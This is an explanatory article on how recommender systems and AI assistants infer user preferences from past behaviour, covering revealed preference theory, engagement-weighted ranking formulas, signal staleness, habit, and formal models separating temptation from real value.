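# How well past behaviour shows what users want: old, habitual and predictable signals in recommender and assistant systems

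## What systems record about users and what they infer from it

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large stock, such as videos, songs, posts or goods, and ranks them for a particular person. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers requests in ordinary language, and the large assistants now carry information about a person from one conversation to the next. Both have to estimate what a person wants, mostly from what that person did or said earlier. The recorded acts they use to infer this are called behavioural signals, and can include a click, a purchase, the time spent on a video or a remark typed into a chat.

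How well these signals show what users want is disputed. People's wants and circumstances change, they repeat things without much thought, and they often click on whatever a system puts at the top of the screen.

### From a log to a feed

YouTube says its main signals are a user's watch history, search history, channel subscriptions, likes and dislikes, the videos they mark "Not interested", and surveys that ask them to rate what they watched. Watch and search histories are implicit feedback, which a system collects as people use it. Ratings, survey answers and instructions are explicit feedback, which users give deliberately. YouTube's homepage relies mostly on watch history, while its choice of the next video depends mainly on the one now playing. Spotify builds what it calls a "taste profile" from what users search for, listen to, skip and save.

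*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages by which big platforms usually turn such a log into what appears on the screen. The system retrieves candidates with rules that take little compute, ranks them with a model that takes more, and then re-ranks them for other purposes such as variety. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a system that gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, then uses a lightweight model to cut them to about 500. Further models predict whether the user will scroll past each post, click its link or stay a while on the linked website. The system orders the posts by a score based on such predictions, with some adjustment to avoid showing several videos in a row.

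Twitter once published how it turned predictions of this kind into a score. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the system estimated the probability of each possible action, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. With invented numbers, a post with a 10% chance of a like (weight 1) and a 2% chance of a reply (weight 10) scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The company chooses the weights, which matter as much as the predictions. Engagement means the behaviour that platforms count and predict in this way, such as clicks, likes, viewing time and return visits. X, formerly Twitter, released new code in January 2026 that still ranks posts by predicted probability of engagement, according to PPC Land, but a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1 has replaced the hand-built features. TikTok also scores videos by how likely the user is to interact with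 them.

Meta's models already take some account of a signal's age, though crudely. They count how often a user saw posts of one type in the past hour, how often the user scrolled quickly past a friend's posts in the past 7 days, how many seconds the user spent on status updates in the past 14 days, and how often the user engaged with sports content in the past 30 days. An action older than the window drops out of that count altogether. Other inputs, such as the total of a user's likes and comments on one friend's posts, have no stated time limit.

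### What an assistant keeps

An assistant's record of a user is mostly text. "Assistant memory" usually means stored facts, summaries or past chats that an assistant consults in later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for relevant material when that seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching everything for every reply. Users can correct outdated items. The current version of the feature keeps a running summary instead of the older version's list of separate items.

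Claude saves individual topics during a chat, and on paid plans it can also search old conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google lets some subscribers connect Gemini to their email, photos, search history and YouTube history. All of these assistants select which stored information to use in an answer. That information may be false or out of date, or the assistant may use accurate information in a conversation where it is irrelevant.

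OpenAI's stated aims for its memory system are to carry useful context forward, to follow the preferences and constraints a user has described, and to stay current as time passes. Its example of the last aim is a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday. The note becomes wrong once that Saturday has passed, even though the user hasn't changed their mind.

The two kinds of record have begun to merge. In most regions, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see since 16 December 2025 (Meta, 2025), while Google's connected apps pass viewing history from the recommender to the assistant. A single old sentence in an assistant's memory can still shape a whole answer, whereas an old click is only one of thousands that a ranking model counts.

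### One user's records

Hanna, an invented user, bought a cot fourteen months ago. She plays the same track every night and watches short videos past midnight. In spring she told her assistant that she was training for a marathon, and in autumn she mentioned a knee operation.

When a shopper buys a cot, the purchase is strong evidence that she wanted one that day, but a shop that keeps showing her cots has missed that the purchase met the need. *ClawRec* (2026), a recommender project built around AI agents, treats this as a distinct kind of error in its scoring guide for descriptions of a user's interests. Under the guide, a good description separates active needs from cooling interests, expired interests and completed one-off tasks. A year later, the purchase still suggests that the household has a child of about a year old (unless the cot was a present), so it may say more about toddlers'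 shoes than it did at the time. Staleness is the loss of a signal's value as evidence because the user's wants or circumstances may have changed since. The same record can therefore be stale for one question and fresh for another.

Hanna's nightly track closely resembles a real case described in Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023). An engineer at the company listened to dance music, funk and West African tracks by day but received recommendations full of sleepy piano, because sleep music made up more than 30% of the engineer's listening and the systems treated every stream as a sign of taste. Colleagues had the same trouble with children's songs and workout music. Spotify found millions of such listeners, who used its recommendations less than others did. It added a button that excludes a playlist from the taste profile, and *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*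 now gives "nightly sleep music" as the standard example.

More than 20 million people had used Spotify's button by October 2023, and they were taking about 4% more of their music from recommendations than before. Part of the rise may be due to differences between people who chose to use the button and those who didn't. Spotify also judged the button by how much people listened, which is another measure of behaviour.

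By default, Claude does not save topics about a person's health. So it could well save Hanna's marathon plan in spring, as a hobby or a project, but not her knee operation in autumn. The assistant would then have the older statement without the newer one that bears on it. Anthropic has good privacy reasons for this default, and users can switch it off. Even with both statements saved, the assistant would have to work out what the operation changed. Hanna may have given up on marathons, which would be a preference change, meaning a real change in what a user wants. Or she may want to run one as much as ever but need a different plan for the next six months.

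### What she will do, what she wants, what she values

A system can try to predict what Hanna will do next or work out what she wants now, or it can aim at what she values on reflection. Discussions of these systems often confuse the three targets. The third is close to what Lazar and colleagues call a considered preference, which is what a person would choose with adequate information, real alternatives and enough self-control.

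Suppose Hanna is watching videos at a quarter past midnight. A system that predicts she will watch another is probably right. She may want to, because this is her only free hour of the day, or she may want to sleep and keep swiping anyway. Her log looks the same either way, and it does not record what she would think about the hour the next morning. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) starts from the observation that many users seem to regret the time they spend using online platforms. It uses a formal model to show that a person can have long sessions and get very little out of them.

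Spotify's engineers faced the same division when deciding where the exclusion button should take effect. Lists that help people return to something, such as Recently Played, mostly kept counting the excluded plays. Discover Weekly, which introduces new music, stopped counting them. Hanna's nightly track is poor evidence of what she would like to discover, even though it is excellent evidence of what she will play tonight.

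Companies' own descriptions do not clearly separate what users value from what they will do. Meta writes that its feed predicts "what you will find most valuable and relevant", but the predictions it lists are overwhelmingly of acts, such as skipping, clicking and watching. Kleinberg et al. (2023) write in *The Inversion Problem* that such algorithms "predict one thing while hoping for another". Predicting acts is practical because the log shows within seconds whether a user watched the next video, so engineers can test and improve such forecasts millions of times a day. They cannot use the log to check guesses about the user's considered preferences.

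Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a system trained to predict behaviour will come to favour fast, emotional responses over deliberate ones, because they are more frequent, more consistent across people and hence easier to predict. Lerman offers this as a framework for research and does not test it experimentally, but it gives a reason to expect that errors about what users want will lean towards their emotional responses.

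Economists traditionally assume that people choose what they prefer, and they call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that the person reports in words, in a rating or through a setting. Stated preferences can also be unreliable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people may not report honestly and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. They also note that some people feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, which makes it harder to justify ranking those people's calm, reflective preferences above their others.

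### How far one act should move the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on what an act shows. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. The rule then reads:

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

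The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if Hanna wants the thing, divided by its probability if she does not. Suppose the odds are even that she wants new running shoes, and she then opens a page that sells them. If 45% of people who want running shoes would open the page, and 5% of people who do not want them would, the ratio is 45 / 5 = 9. Multiplying the even odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, so the probability that she wants the shoes is now 90%. If both groups had been equally likely to open the page, the ratio would have been 1, and the visit would not have been evidence either way.

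An old visit is weaker evidence of what she wants now because the 90% applies to the day of the visit, and her wants are more likely to have changed the longer ago that was. A predictable visit can also be weaker evidence. If whatever made it easy to forecast would have led her to the page whether or not she wanted shoes, the ratio is closer to 1.

The arithmetic is simple, but it needs two probabilities that are not in the log. The log records how many people opened the page but not how many of them wanted shoes, so someone has to add a theory of how people act on what they want. *MindZero* (2026), a method for assistants that try to help before anyone asks, uses Bayesian reasoning to infer a user's latest goals and beliefs from everything the user has done so far. Exact inference can require too much computation, because a person might have any of countless goals, and the system must work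 out how someone with each goal would have acted.

Predictability here means how confidently a forecaster could have predicted an act before it happened. Acts can be predictable for several reasons, which show quite different things about the user. If Hanna plays every new album by a band she loves, her plays are easy to predict because her taste is stable. They are still good evidence that she likes the band, since people who do not care for it seldom play its albums. The track she plays every night may instead be a habit, a learned response that a familiar cue, such as getting into bed, triggers with little regard to her present goals. Default settings also make acts predictable. Spotify adds recommended tracks at the end of a playlist unless the listener turns autoplay off, so the log includes some plays that no one chose.

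The last source of predictable behaviour is the system's own influence. Meta predicts whether a user will scroll past a post partly from the post's position in the feed, which Meta's own ranking decides. Lerman describes the resulting loop, in which data on people's behaviour train the algorithm, the algorithm determines what they see, and what they see shapes their next behaviour. A forecast based on Hanna's taste succeeds because she wants the thing, but one based on a habit, a default or a prominent position might succeed even if she doesn't.

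Habits also differ from automatic choices, which people make quickly and with little deliberation, even the first time. Tapping on an alarming headline is one example. Automatic choices are not always a poor guide to what someone wants. Kleinberg et al. note that in familiar surroundings, where people have had practice, quick responses can serve them better than careful ones.

Some researchers and companies think systems should rely on behaviour because it is the most plentiful and reliable evidence of what users want. Others think systems should infer the state of mind behind an act, and still others think systems should ask the user. They also disagree about how quickly signals go out of date, whether habitual acts show what people want, how much systems shape the behaviour they learn from, and whether a user's history should ever override a present request.

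## The case for trusting what people do

Economists argued for relying on behaviour long before recommenders existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that theories of consumer choice still relied on utility, the satisfaction people supposedly get from goods, although nobody could observe it. Other economists had turned to weaker ideas, such as how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another, but Samuelson thought the same objection applied to these. According to Alan Isaac's 2008 lecture notes, Samuelson hoped to rid the theory of any "vestigial traces of the utility concept" and to start from what people buy at given prices.

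### Consistent and inconsistent choices

The result was revealed preference theory. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out its simplest test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person who picks one bundle of goods when another is affordable should not pick the second bundle at another time when the first is affordable.

Suppose Hanna buys films and albums. Basket A holds three films and one album, and basket B holds one film and three albums. In the first week films cost £3 and albums £2, so A costs £11 and B costs £9. She buys A. She could have had B for less, so by Samuelson's reasoning she prefers A.

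In the second week the price of films rises to £6, so A costs £20 and B costs £12. She has £12 to spend and buys B. Her two choices are consistent, because she couldn't afford A this time. But suppose films had instead fallen to £2 and albums had risen to £3, so that A cost £9 and B cost £11. If she had still bought B, she would have broken the axiom, and no fixed ranking of the two baskets could explain both purchases.

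Later economists extended the test to chains of choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) and showed how to run it on a finite list of purchases. If the list passes, the purchases maximise some utility function, so the person acts as if pursuing a stable goal, and the economist needn't ask what it is. Varian, in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, checked 38 consumers and found their choices very close to this ideal. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that whole households often fail such tests, and economists have responded by modelling a household as several people who bargain. A family's shared streaming account might look erratic for the same reason.

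The tests compare choices from different dates and assume that the person's tastes haven't changed. A conflict between an old choice and a new one may therefore be a mistake or a change in preference, and we can't tell which from the axiom alone. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, argues that newer methods can describe changing tastes as well as test for rationality. Habits are harder to account for. Isaac, drawing on the economist Robert Pollak, points out that rational consumers who know that their purchases will shape their later tastes would plan a lifetime of buying at once. Each person would then provide only one observation, with nothing to compare it to.

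### The engineers' version

Most feeds have no prices, so users spend time rather than money, and they choose only among the items on the screen. For practical reasons, recommender engineers mostly kept the assumption that people choose what they prefer and dropped the consistency test. Data on behaviour is plentiful and users do nothing extra to provide it, whereas the value someone gets from a video is hard to measure. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) gives this difficulty as the reason most systems optimise clicks, purchases or viewing time.

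Past behaviour can also predict later behaviour better than what people say. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those employees planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. A forecaster who assumed that everyone would carry on as before would have been right nearly every time. This is a good argument for using past behaviour to predict contributions, but it doesn't show that the employees were content with how much they saved.

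There is also a moral argument for respecting people's choices. Beshears and colleagues say that when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the parlour should cater to that preference. They criticise revealed preference in many settings, but if they had to choose between government paternalism and leaving consumers free to decide, they would leave consumers free "without hesitation". Paternalism is also a worry when a company overrides its users' choices, because the company has to replace those choices with its own idea of what is good for users.

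X has moved further towards using signals that users give off in passing. The formula Twitter published in 2023 apparently left out predictions of whether a user would pause on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute approved of the omission because people often stare at things they would never choose to share. By January 2026, the code predicted how long a user would dwell on a post and whether they would view a video or enlarge a photo, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

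### Who sets the weights

Users' choices cannot determine how these predictions should be combined. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reader's account of an update to X's code, describes about sixty predictions for each post, which are combined in a weighted sum like the one Twitter once published. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. Each second of predicted viewing adds 0.004.

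The weights multiply the probability that this particular user will act, not the number of people who have already acted, so the claim, based on that last figure, that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to matter. A 0.1% chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score, a little less than half of what a 100% chance of a like would add.

In 2023 the weight for a like was also 0.5, but a reply had a weight of 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The difference is enough to change what people see. Take two invented posts and ignore everything except likes and replies:

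| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a lake | 40% | 1% | 0.335 | 0.25 |
| Jibe at a politician | 10% | 3% | 0.455 | 0.20 |

The jibe ranks first under the older weight and the lake ranks first under the newer one, even though the user's predicted behaviour is the same in both cases. X's updated code also raises the reply weight to 20 for some original posts between people who follow each other, which would put the jibe back on top with a score of 0.65 to the lake's 0.40.

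Revealed preference theory doesn't help us choose between these weights, because someone who likes the photo and answers the jibe has not picked one over the other the way Hanna picked a basket. Researchers who studied X also told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that a reply is not always a sign of approval.

### When choices hide preferences

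The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen challenged revealed preference theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Older theories began with something a person was after, such as pleasure, and judged choices by how well they served it. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, revealed preference theory starts with the choices and checks them only against one another, so it leaves out the person's motive.

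In Sen's best-known example, a guest who would enjoy an apple takes one when the bowl holds two, but leaves the last one for somebody else. The guest chooses an apple over nothing in the first case and nothing over an apple in the second, which looks contradictory only if you ignore manners. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms.

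Recommenders often run into this problem. If Hanna skips a film on Tuesday because she has promised to watch it with her sister on Friday, the skip looks like a lack of interest. In *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, Hédoin (2016) argues that modern versions of the theory escape part of Sen's objection, but that the objection still has force outside consumer choice and markets, partly because preferences can be incomplete. A feed with no prices, full of videos the user has never heard of, seems much closer to those non-market settings than to a grocer's shop.

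Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make choices a poor guide to people's real interests. The first is passive choice. They cite four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled everyone and let them opt out, the figures were 86% to 96%. The new default is unlikely to have changed what half the workforce wanted, so enrolment was a poor guide to employees' preferences. Autoplay creates the same problem, because a system can record a video as watched when the user merely didn't stop it.

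Complexity can also make people's choices a poor guide to what they want. In one set of savings plans, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. Marketing by third parties can also mislead people, and Beshears and colleagues point to investors who pay far more than they need to for essentially the same index fund. A lack of personal experience can have a similar effect. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, presumably not because they want to.

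The fifth condition is choice over time. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, an effort of 4 units brings a benefit of 6 units later, and the person gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. For Hanna, the effort is switching off her videos at midnight and the benefit is a better morning. At noon both lie ahead, so the plan is worth −4/2 + 6/2 = +1 and she intends to stop. At midnight the effort is immediate, so stopping is worth −4 + 6/2 = −1 and she watches another. Her choices at noon and midnight reveal opposite preferences, and more data of either kind would not show which deserves priority.

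Beshears and colleagues still treat behaviour as evidence, but they would give more weight to choices that people make with experience or have to make for themselves. One firm told new employees to decide about the savings plan within 30 days, and about 95% did. Enrolment was between the rates seen when employees had to opt in and when they were enrolled automatically, somewhat closer to the latter. The argument about experience is also a reason not to dismiss every repeated act as routine, at least where circumstances stay the same and mistakes have consequences that people notice. People see a late fee on their bill, but nothing similar alerts them to an hour spent on mediocre videos.

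### A user who always chooses well

In Besbes and colleagues' model, maximising engagement can serve users badly even though they never procrastinate or misjudge anything.

On each visit, the platform shows the user two items. The user chooses the better one, or neither if doing something else is worth more. Popular items have an average value of 1 to every user, and doing something else has an average value of 0. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few enthusiasts and −1 to everyone else, so that their average value across all users is 0. For example, if one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, that user values niche items at 99. The value of each item also varies randomly around what is typical of its kind. The platform doesn't know at the start which users are enthusiasts.

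The model's formulas allow a comparison of two screens, each shown to 100 users. If everyone sees two popular items, about 84 users pick something, and the total value to users is about 186. If everyone sees one popular and one niche item, the enthusiast gains a lot, but the other users in effect lose an option, so only about 76 users pick something. The total value still rises to about 238, of which the enthusiast gets 99.

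Counting picks favours the first screen because a view worth 99 and a view worth 1 each count as one view. Besbes and colleagues prove that when enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show a niche item, so it never finds out who would have loved one. The log will look as if it came from users with uniform tastes, even though none of them made a bad choice.

Their remedy is to start by showing one popular item and one niche item. After each visit, the system uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how likely the user is to be an enthusiast, based on what the user did. If the estimate falls below its starting point, the system switches to two popular items. When enthusiasts are very rare, they also value niche items so highly that they almost always take them, so one refusal is enough to rule a user out as an enthusiast. About 91% of non-enthusiasts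 refuse the niche item on the first visit.

The platform therefore loses less engagement from this experiment when it gives more weight to future visits. If it counts only the present visit, it loses 10.6% of engagement and users gain 29.3% in value. If it gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, it loses 0.12% and users gain 53.4%.

These gains are large and the losses small, but they come from an extreme case. As enthusiasts become rarer in the model, each one's enjoyment grows to keep the average at zero, so the whole improvement goes to an ever-smaller group while everyone else does slightly worse during the trial visits. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with more realistic tastes, in which the platform did not know in advance what either kind of item was worth. The pattern held when users who liked niche items were uncommon, though not in every setting. The model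 leaves out boredom and changes in taste over time, so it can't be used to judge old signals.

The remedy learns everything from users' choices, without ratings or surveys. In this model, behaviour is good evidence of what people want, but the number of times they act is a bad thing to maximise. Arguments for trusting behaviour tend not to separate these two uses of it.

### The defence of behaviour

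Defenders can accept most of this and still prefer behaviour to the alternatives. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that the options open to users limit what their behaviour can show, but they find stated preferences unreliable too. Building a system on stated intentions is risky, as shown by the undersavers who planned to save more and did not. Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take such reports at face value, but they think it would be strange to ignore people's own views entirely when working out what they want.

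Defenders can also say that bad weights are a fault in a particular formula, which companies can fix. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that platforms change their weights frequently. It also welcomed the heavy weight that Twitter gave to negative feedback, because this let users improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. X's updated code has a modest version of the remedy for missing niche items. It can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed, where users can respond to it.

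This is a reasonable defence of behaviour as evidence, but it doesn't explain how a company would recognise a bad weight. Engineers can lower the weight on replies and see whether people come back more often, but return visits are engagement too. To find out whether users were glad to see the posts they argued with, engineers must either have a theory of what users were thinking when they replied or ask them.

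## The case for inferring the state of mind behind an act

Kleinberg et al. use the term "inversion problem" for the task of working backwards from what people do to what they want. They think this task has to start with theory.

Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. It reliably restocks the milk, and it sometimes orders samples of things the owner has never heard of but turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and used to limit it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the owner empties every bag, the pantry replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of those. Before long the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

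The contents of a pantry are a good predictor of what its owner will eat. Another year of records would improve the predictions but would not show whether the owner was glad to have the Doritos, which is why Kleinberg et al. say that more data alone is not a solution. They compare anyone who studies behaviour to the commander of a windowless submarine, who knows only how long sound waves take to return. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so an echo that returns after two seconds comes from something about 1,500 metres away. To calculate that distance, the commander needs to know the speed of sound, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity and cannot be learned from more echo times.

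Kleinberg et al. argue that clicks need interpretation even though their meaning seems obvious, just as sonar readings need physics to make sense of them. They find the same failure to interpret behaviour in software that imitates experts. A program trained on radiologists' reports learns what a radiologist would say about an X-ray, including what a tired one would say. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but Kleinberg et al. knew of no such program that accounted for fatigue.

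The preferences they mean are close to considered preferences, which they accept nobody can measure exactly. Their essay does not include a finished method for inferring these preferences. Other researchers have built formal models that try to infer them from how long people stay, how soon they come back, and how their ratings differ from their choices.

### A feed that is hard to leave

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by three of the same authors, imagines a platform that only wants to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the video now playing, and a deliberate self, which thinks ahead. The model calls them system 1 and system 2, and it treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones. It has four parameters:

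- *v* is the average value of a video to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one video takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each video, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a video makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one. The model's name for this is "moreishness".

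Suppose Hanna opens the app. As long as her deliberate self wants more, she keeps watching. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* to her. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to hook her impulsive self. She watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, gets nothing from them, and loses *W* each time. Adding the two phases together gives:

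average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* makes the session longer and less valuable. If its net value falls below zero, her deliberate self, which knows from experience how these visits go, doesn't open the app.

The table works this out for *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Chance she still wants more (*q*) | Moreishness (*p*) | Average videos per session | Net value to her |
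|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first row she watches two videos, each worth 3 − 1 = 2 to her, and leaves. In the third row she watches the same two and then three more that she doesn't want, so she ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. A company that tried increasingly moreish videos would see her sessions grow from two videos to six. Once *p* passed 0.8, she would quit without warning. When only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

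The third and fifth rows differ only in that *p* and *q* are swapped. Both have the same average session length, but the fifth is worth seven times as much to her. The swap leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so however many sessions the company recorded, it could not tell from their lengths which row it was in.

In the model, a moreish feed makes Hanna more predictable but makes each view weaker evidence of what she wants. If her deliberate self still wants more, she is certain to watch another video. If it has had enough, she goes on with probability *p*, so the likelihood ratio for watching another is 1/*p*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she still wants more. With *p* at 0.1, the ratio is 10, and seeing her watch another raises that probability to 91%. If the feed is more moreish and *p* is 0.75, the ratio is 1.33, and the probability rises only to 57%. Yet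 her behaviour is easier to forecast in the second case, because she goes on 88% of the time, compared with 55% in the first.

Moreishness isn't always bad in this model. If the more moreish videos are also better, so that *v* = 3 + 2*p*, Hanna does best at *p* = 0.5, where her net value is 5 rather than 4. Longer sessions can also be worse for her without any impulse. For example, someone who needs to fix a tap may have to watch a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. With *p* = 0, *q* = 0.8 and *v* = 1.5, Hanna watches five videos for a net value of 2.5, less than she gets from the two videos in the first row.

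In the model, maximising engagement can fail users only if the content that engages them most is more moreish than the content that serves them best, or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per video. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is worth about the same, maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible. The paper compares such a platform to a host who keeps refilling the salad bowl, which does no harm, whereas refilling the crisps might.

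### The delay before a return

The timing of return visits may contain information that a count of them misses. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, also divide the user into an impulsive and a deliberate self, but they look at when people come back. They assume that a useful session raises the chance of a return visit for a long time, whereas the pull of a merely tempting one soon wears off.

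They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Each user has a constant base rate of visits, and every past session adds to it. A session that took place a time *t* ago adds:

*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*t*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*t*)

The first term is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of usefulness. *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average numbers of extra visits the session sets off through impulse and usefulness, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the speeds at which these effects fade, with *b*₁ larger than *b*₂. The system describes each item by a list of numbers and each user by two lists, one for what tempts them and one for what is useful to them. *a*₁ and *a*₂ depend on how well the session's items match each list.

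Two invented sessions, an hour of pranks and an hour of cookery lessons, each lead directly to half an extra visit on average. For the pranks, impulse accounts for 0.4 of a visit and usefulness for 0.1. For the lessons, the figures are reversed. In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set the decay rates to 4 for impulse (*b*₁) and 1 for usefulness (*b*₂). If *t* is in days, the pranks at first raise the rate of return by 1.7 visits a day and the lessons by 0.8. A day later, the pranks raise it by 0.07 and the lessons by 0.15. About 30% of the extra visits from the lessons come after the first day, compared with 9% for the pranks.

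Agarwal and colleagues prove that only one set of parameters fits a given pattern of this kind, and that the standard method of estimation, maximum likelihood, approaches the true values as the data grow. A platform could therefore work out what is useful to a person from their visits alone, without asking. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The two effects fade at different speeds.
- The link between a session's content and its effects has a known mathematical form.
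- What the platform shows does not depend on when the user came before.
- The sessions are varied enough to test every dimension of the user's tastes, and the selection stays fixed for at least one stretch of time.

The third assumption would be hard to meet in practice. Meta's feed, for example, factors in what a user saw in the past hour, so what it shows depends on when the user last visited.

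In tests on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes, the method recovered the parameters well with enough data, and ranking items by their estimated usefulness gave users as much value as the set-up allowed. Ranking by a mixture of usefulness and temptation, which stood in for engagement, gave almost half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. But when the two effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of the user's tastes were very poor.

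One of these experiments used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool users who seem very similar, but the platform would have to decide which users are similar before it knew what any of them wanted.

A more basic difficulty is that some impulses last. Agarwal and colleagues do not model long-term addiction, and they accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. Someone who has opened the same app every morning for years without benefit could look like someone the app helps. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention are correlated. They expect their method to be a better guide than engagement on average, even if the model is only roughly right, but they have not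 tested it on real users.

A platform that adopted this method would also have to be careful about what it maximised. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could raise its daily user count by making sessions so tempting that people kept coming back on impulse. The delay before a return helps only if the company uses it to estimate usefulness and then ranks by that estimate.

### What people choose and how they rate it

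*Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build a model around experiences like this. Every item has some enrichment, which is its real value to a particular user, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal apart from that value. The user picks the option with the highest choice score and afterwards rates it according to a feedback score:

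choice score = *c* × enrichment + (1 − *c*) × temptation

feedback score = *f* × enrichment + (1 − *f*) × temptation

The crucial assumption is that *f* is larger than *c*, meaning that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Anwar and colleagues justify this by pointing out that rating usually involves more reflection than choosing. Temptation can still influence a rating.

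The table uses invented items, with *c* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.75, which are close to the most common values in their simulations.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prank video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

If a platform knew both scores and both weights, it could calculate an item's enrichment and temptation. Only an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 would give the documentary's scores. In practice, the platform sees only which items people pick and how they rate them, and has to estimate the rest. If *f* and *c* were equal, the two formulas would be the same, so no amount of data would separate enrichment from temptation. Agarwal and colleagues' model also can't separate its two effects when they fade at the same speed.

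The user can also do something other than use the platform. Suppose Hanna's alternative is a gambling app with an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 7, which gives it a choice score of 5.25. If the platform offers only the documentary, because it has the best ratings, she gambles instead and gets an enrichment of 0. The prank video and the popular science show both have higher choice scores than the gambling app, so either would keep her from gambling. The show is the best recommendation because it gives her an enrichment of 6, compared with 2 for the video.

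Now suppose she has an exam tomorrow, and revising has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3, for a choice score of 4.5. The documentary is now the best recommendation, because she will ignore it and revise. An extra recommendation can do harm in this model, whereas a person who always chose well could turn it down.

Anwar and colleagues prove that when the platform knows everything except which alternative the user will have, the best strategy is to offer whatever is expected to lead to the most enrichment in the current round, given that the user may reject it. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy beat recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It also did so when the platform had to estimate the quantities from past behaviour and ratings, although the platform still needed to know how enriching the alternatives were on average. Where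 the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks worked better than recommending by ratings, because it kept people away from the worse alternatives.

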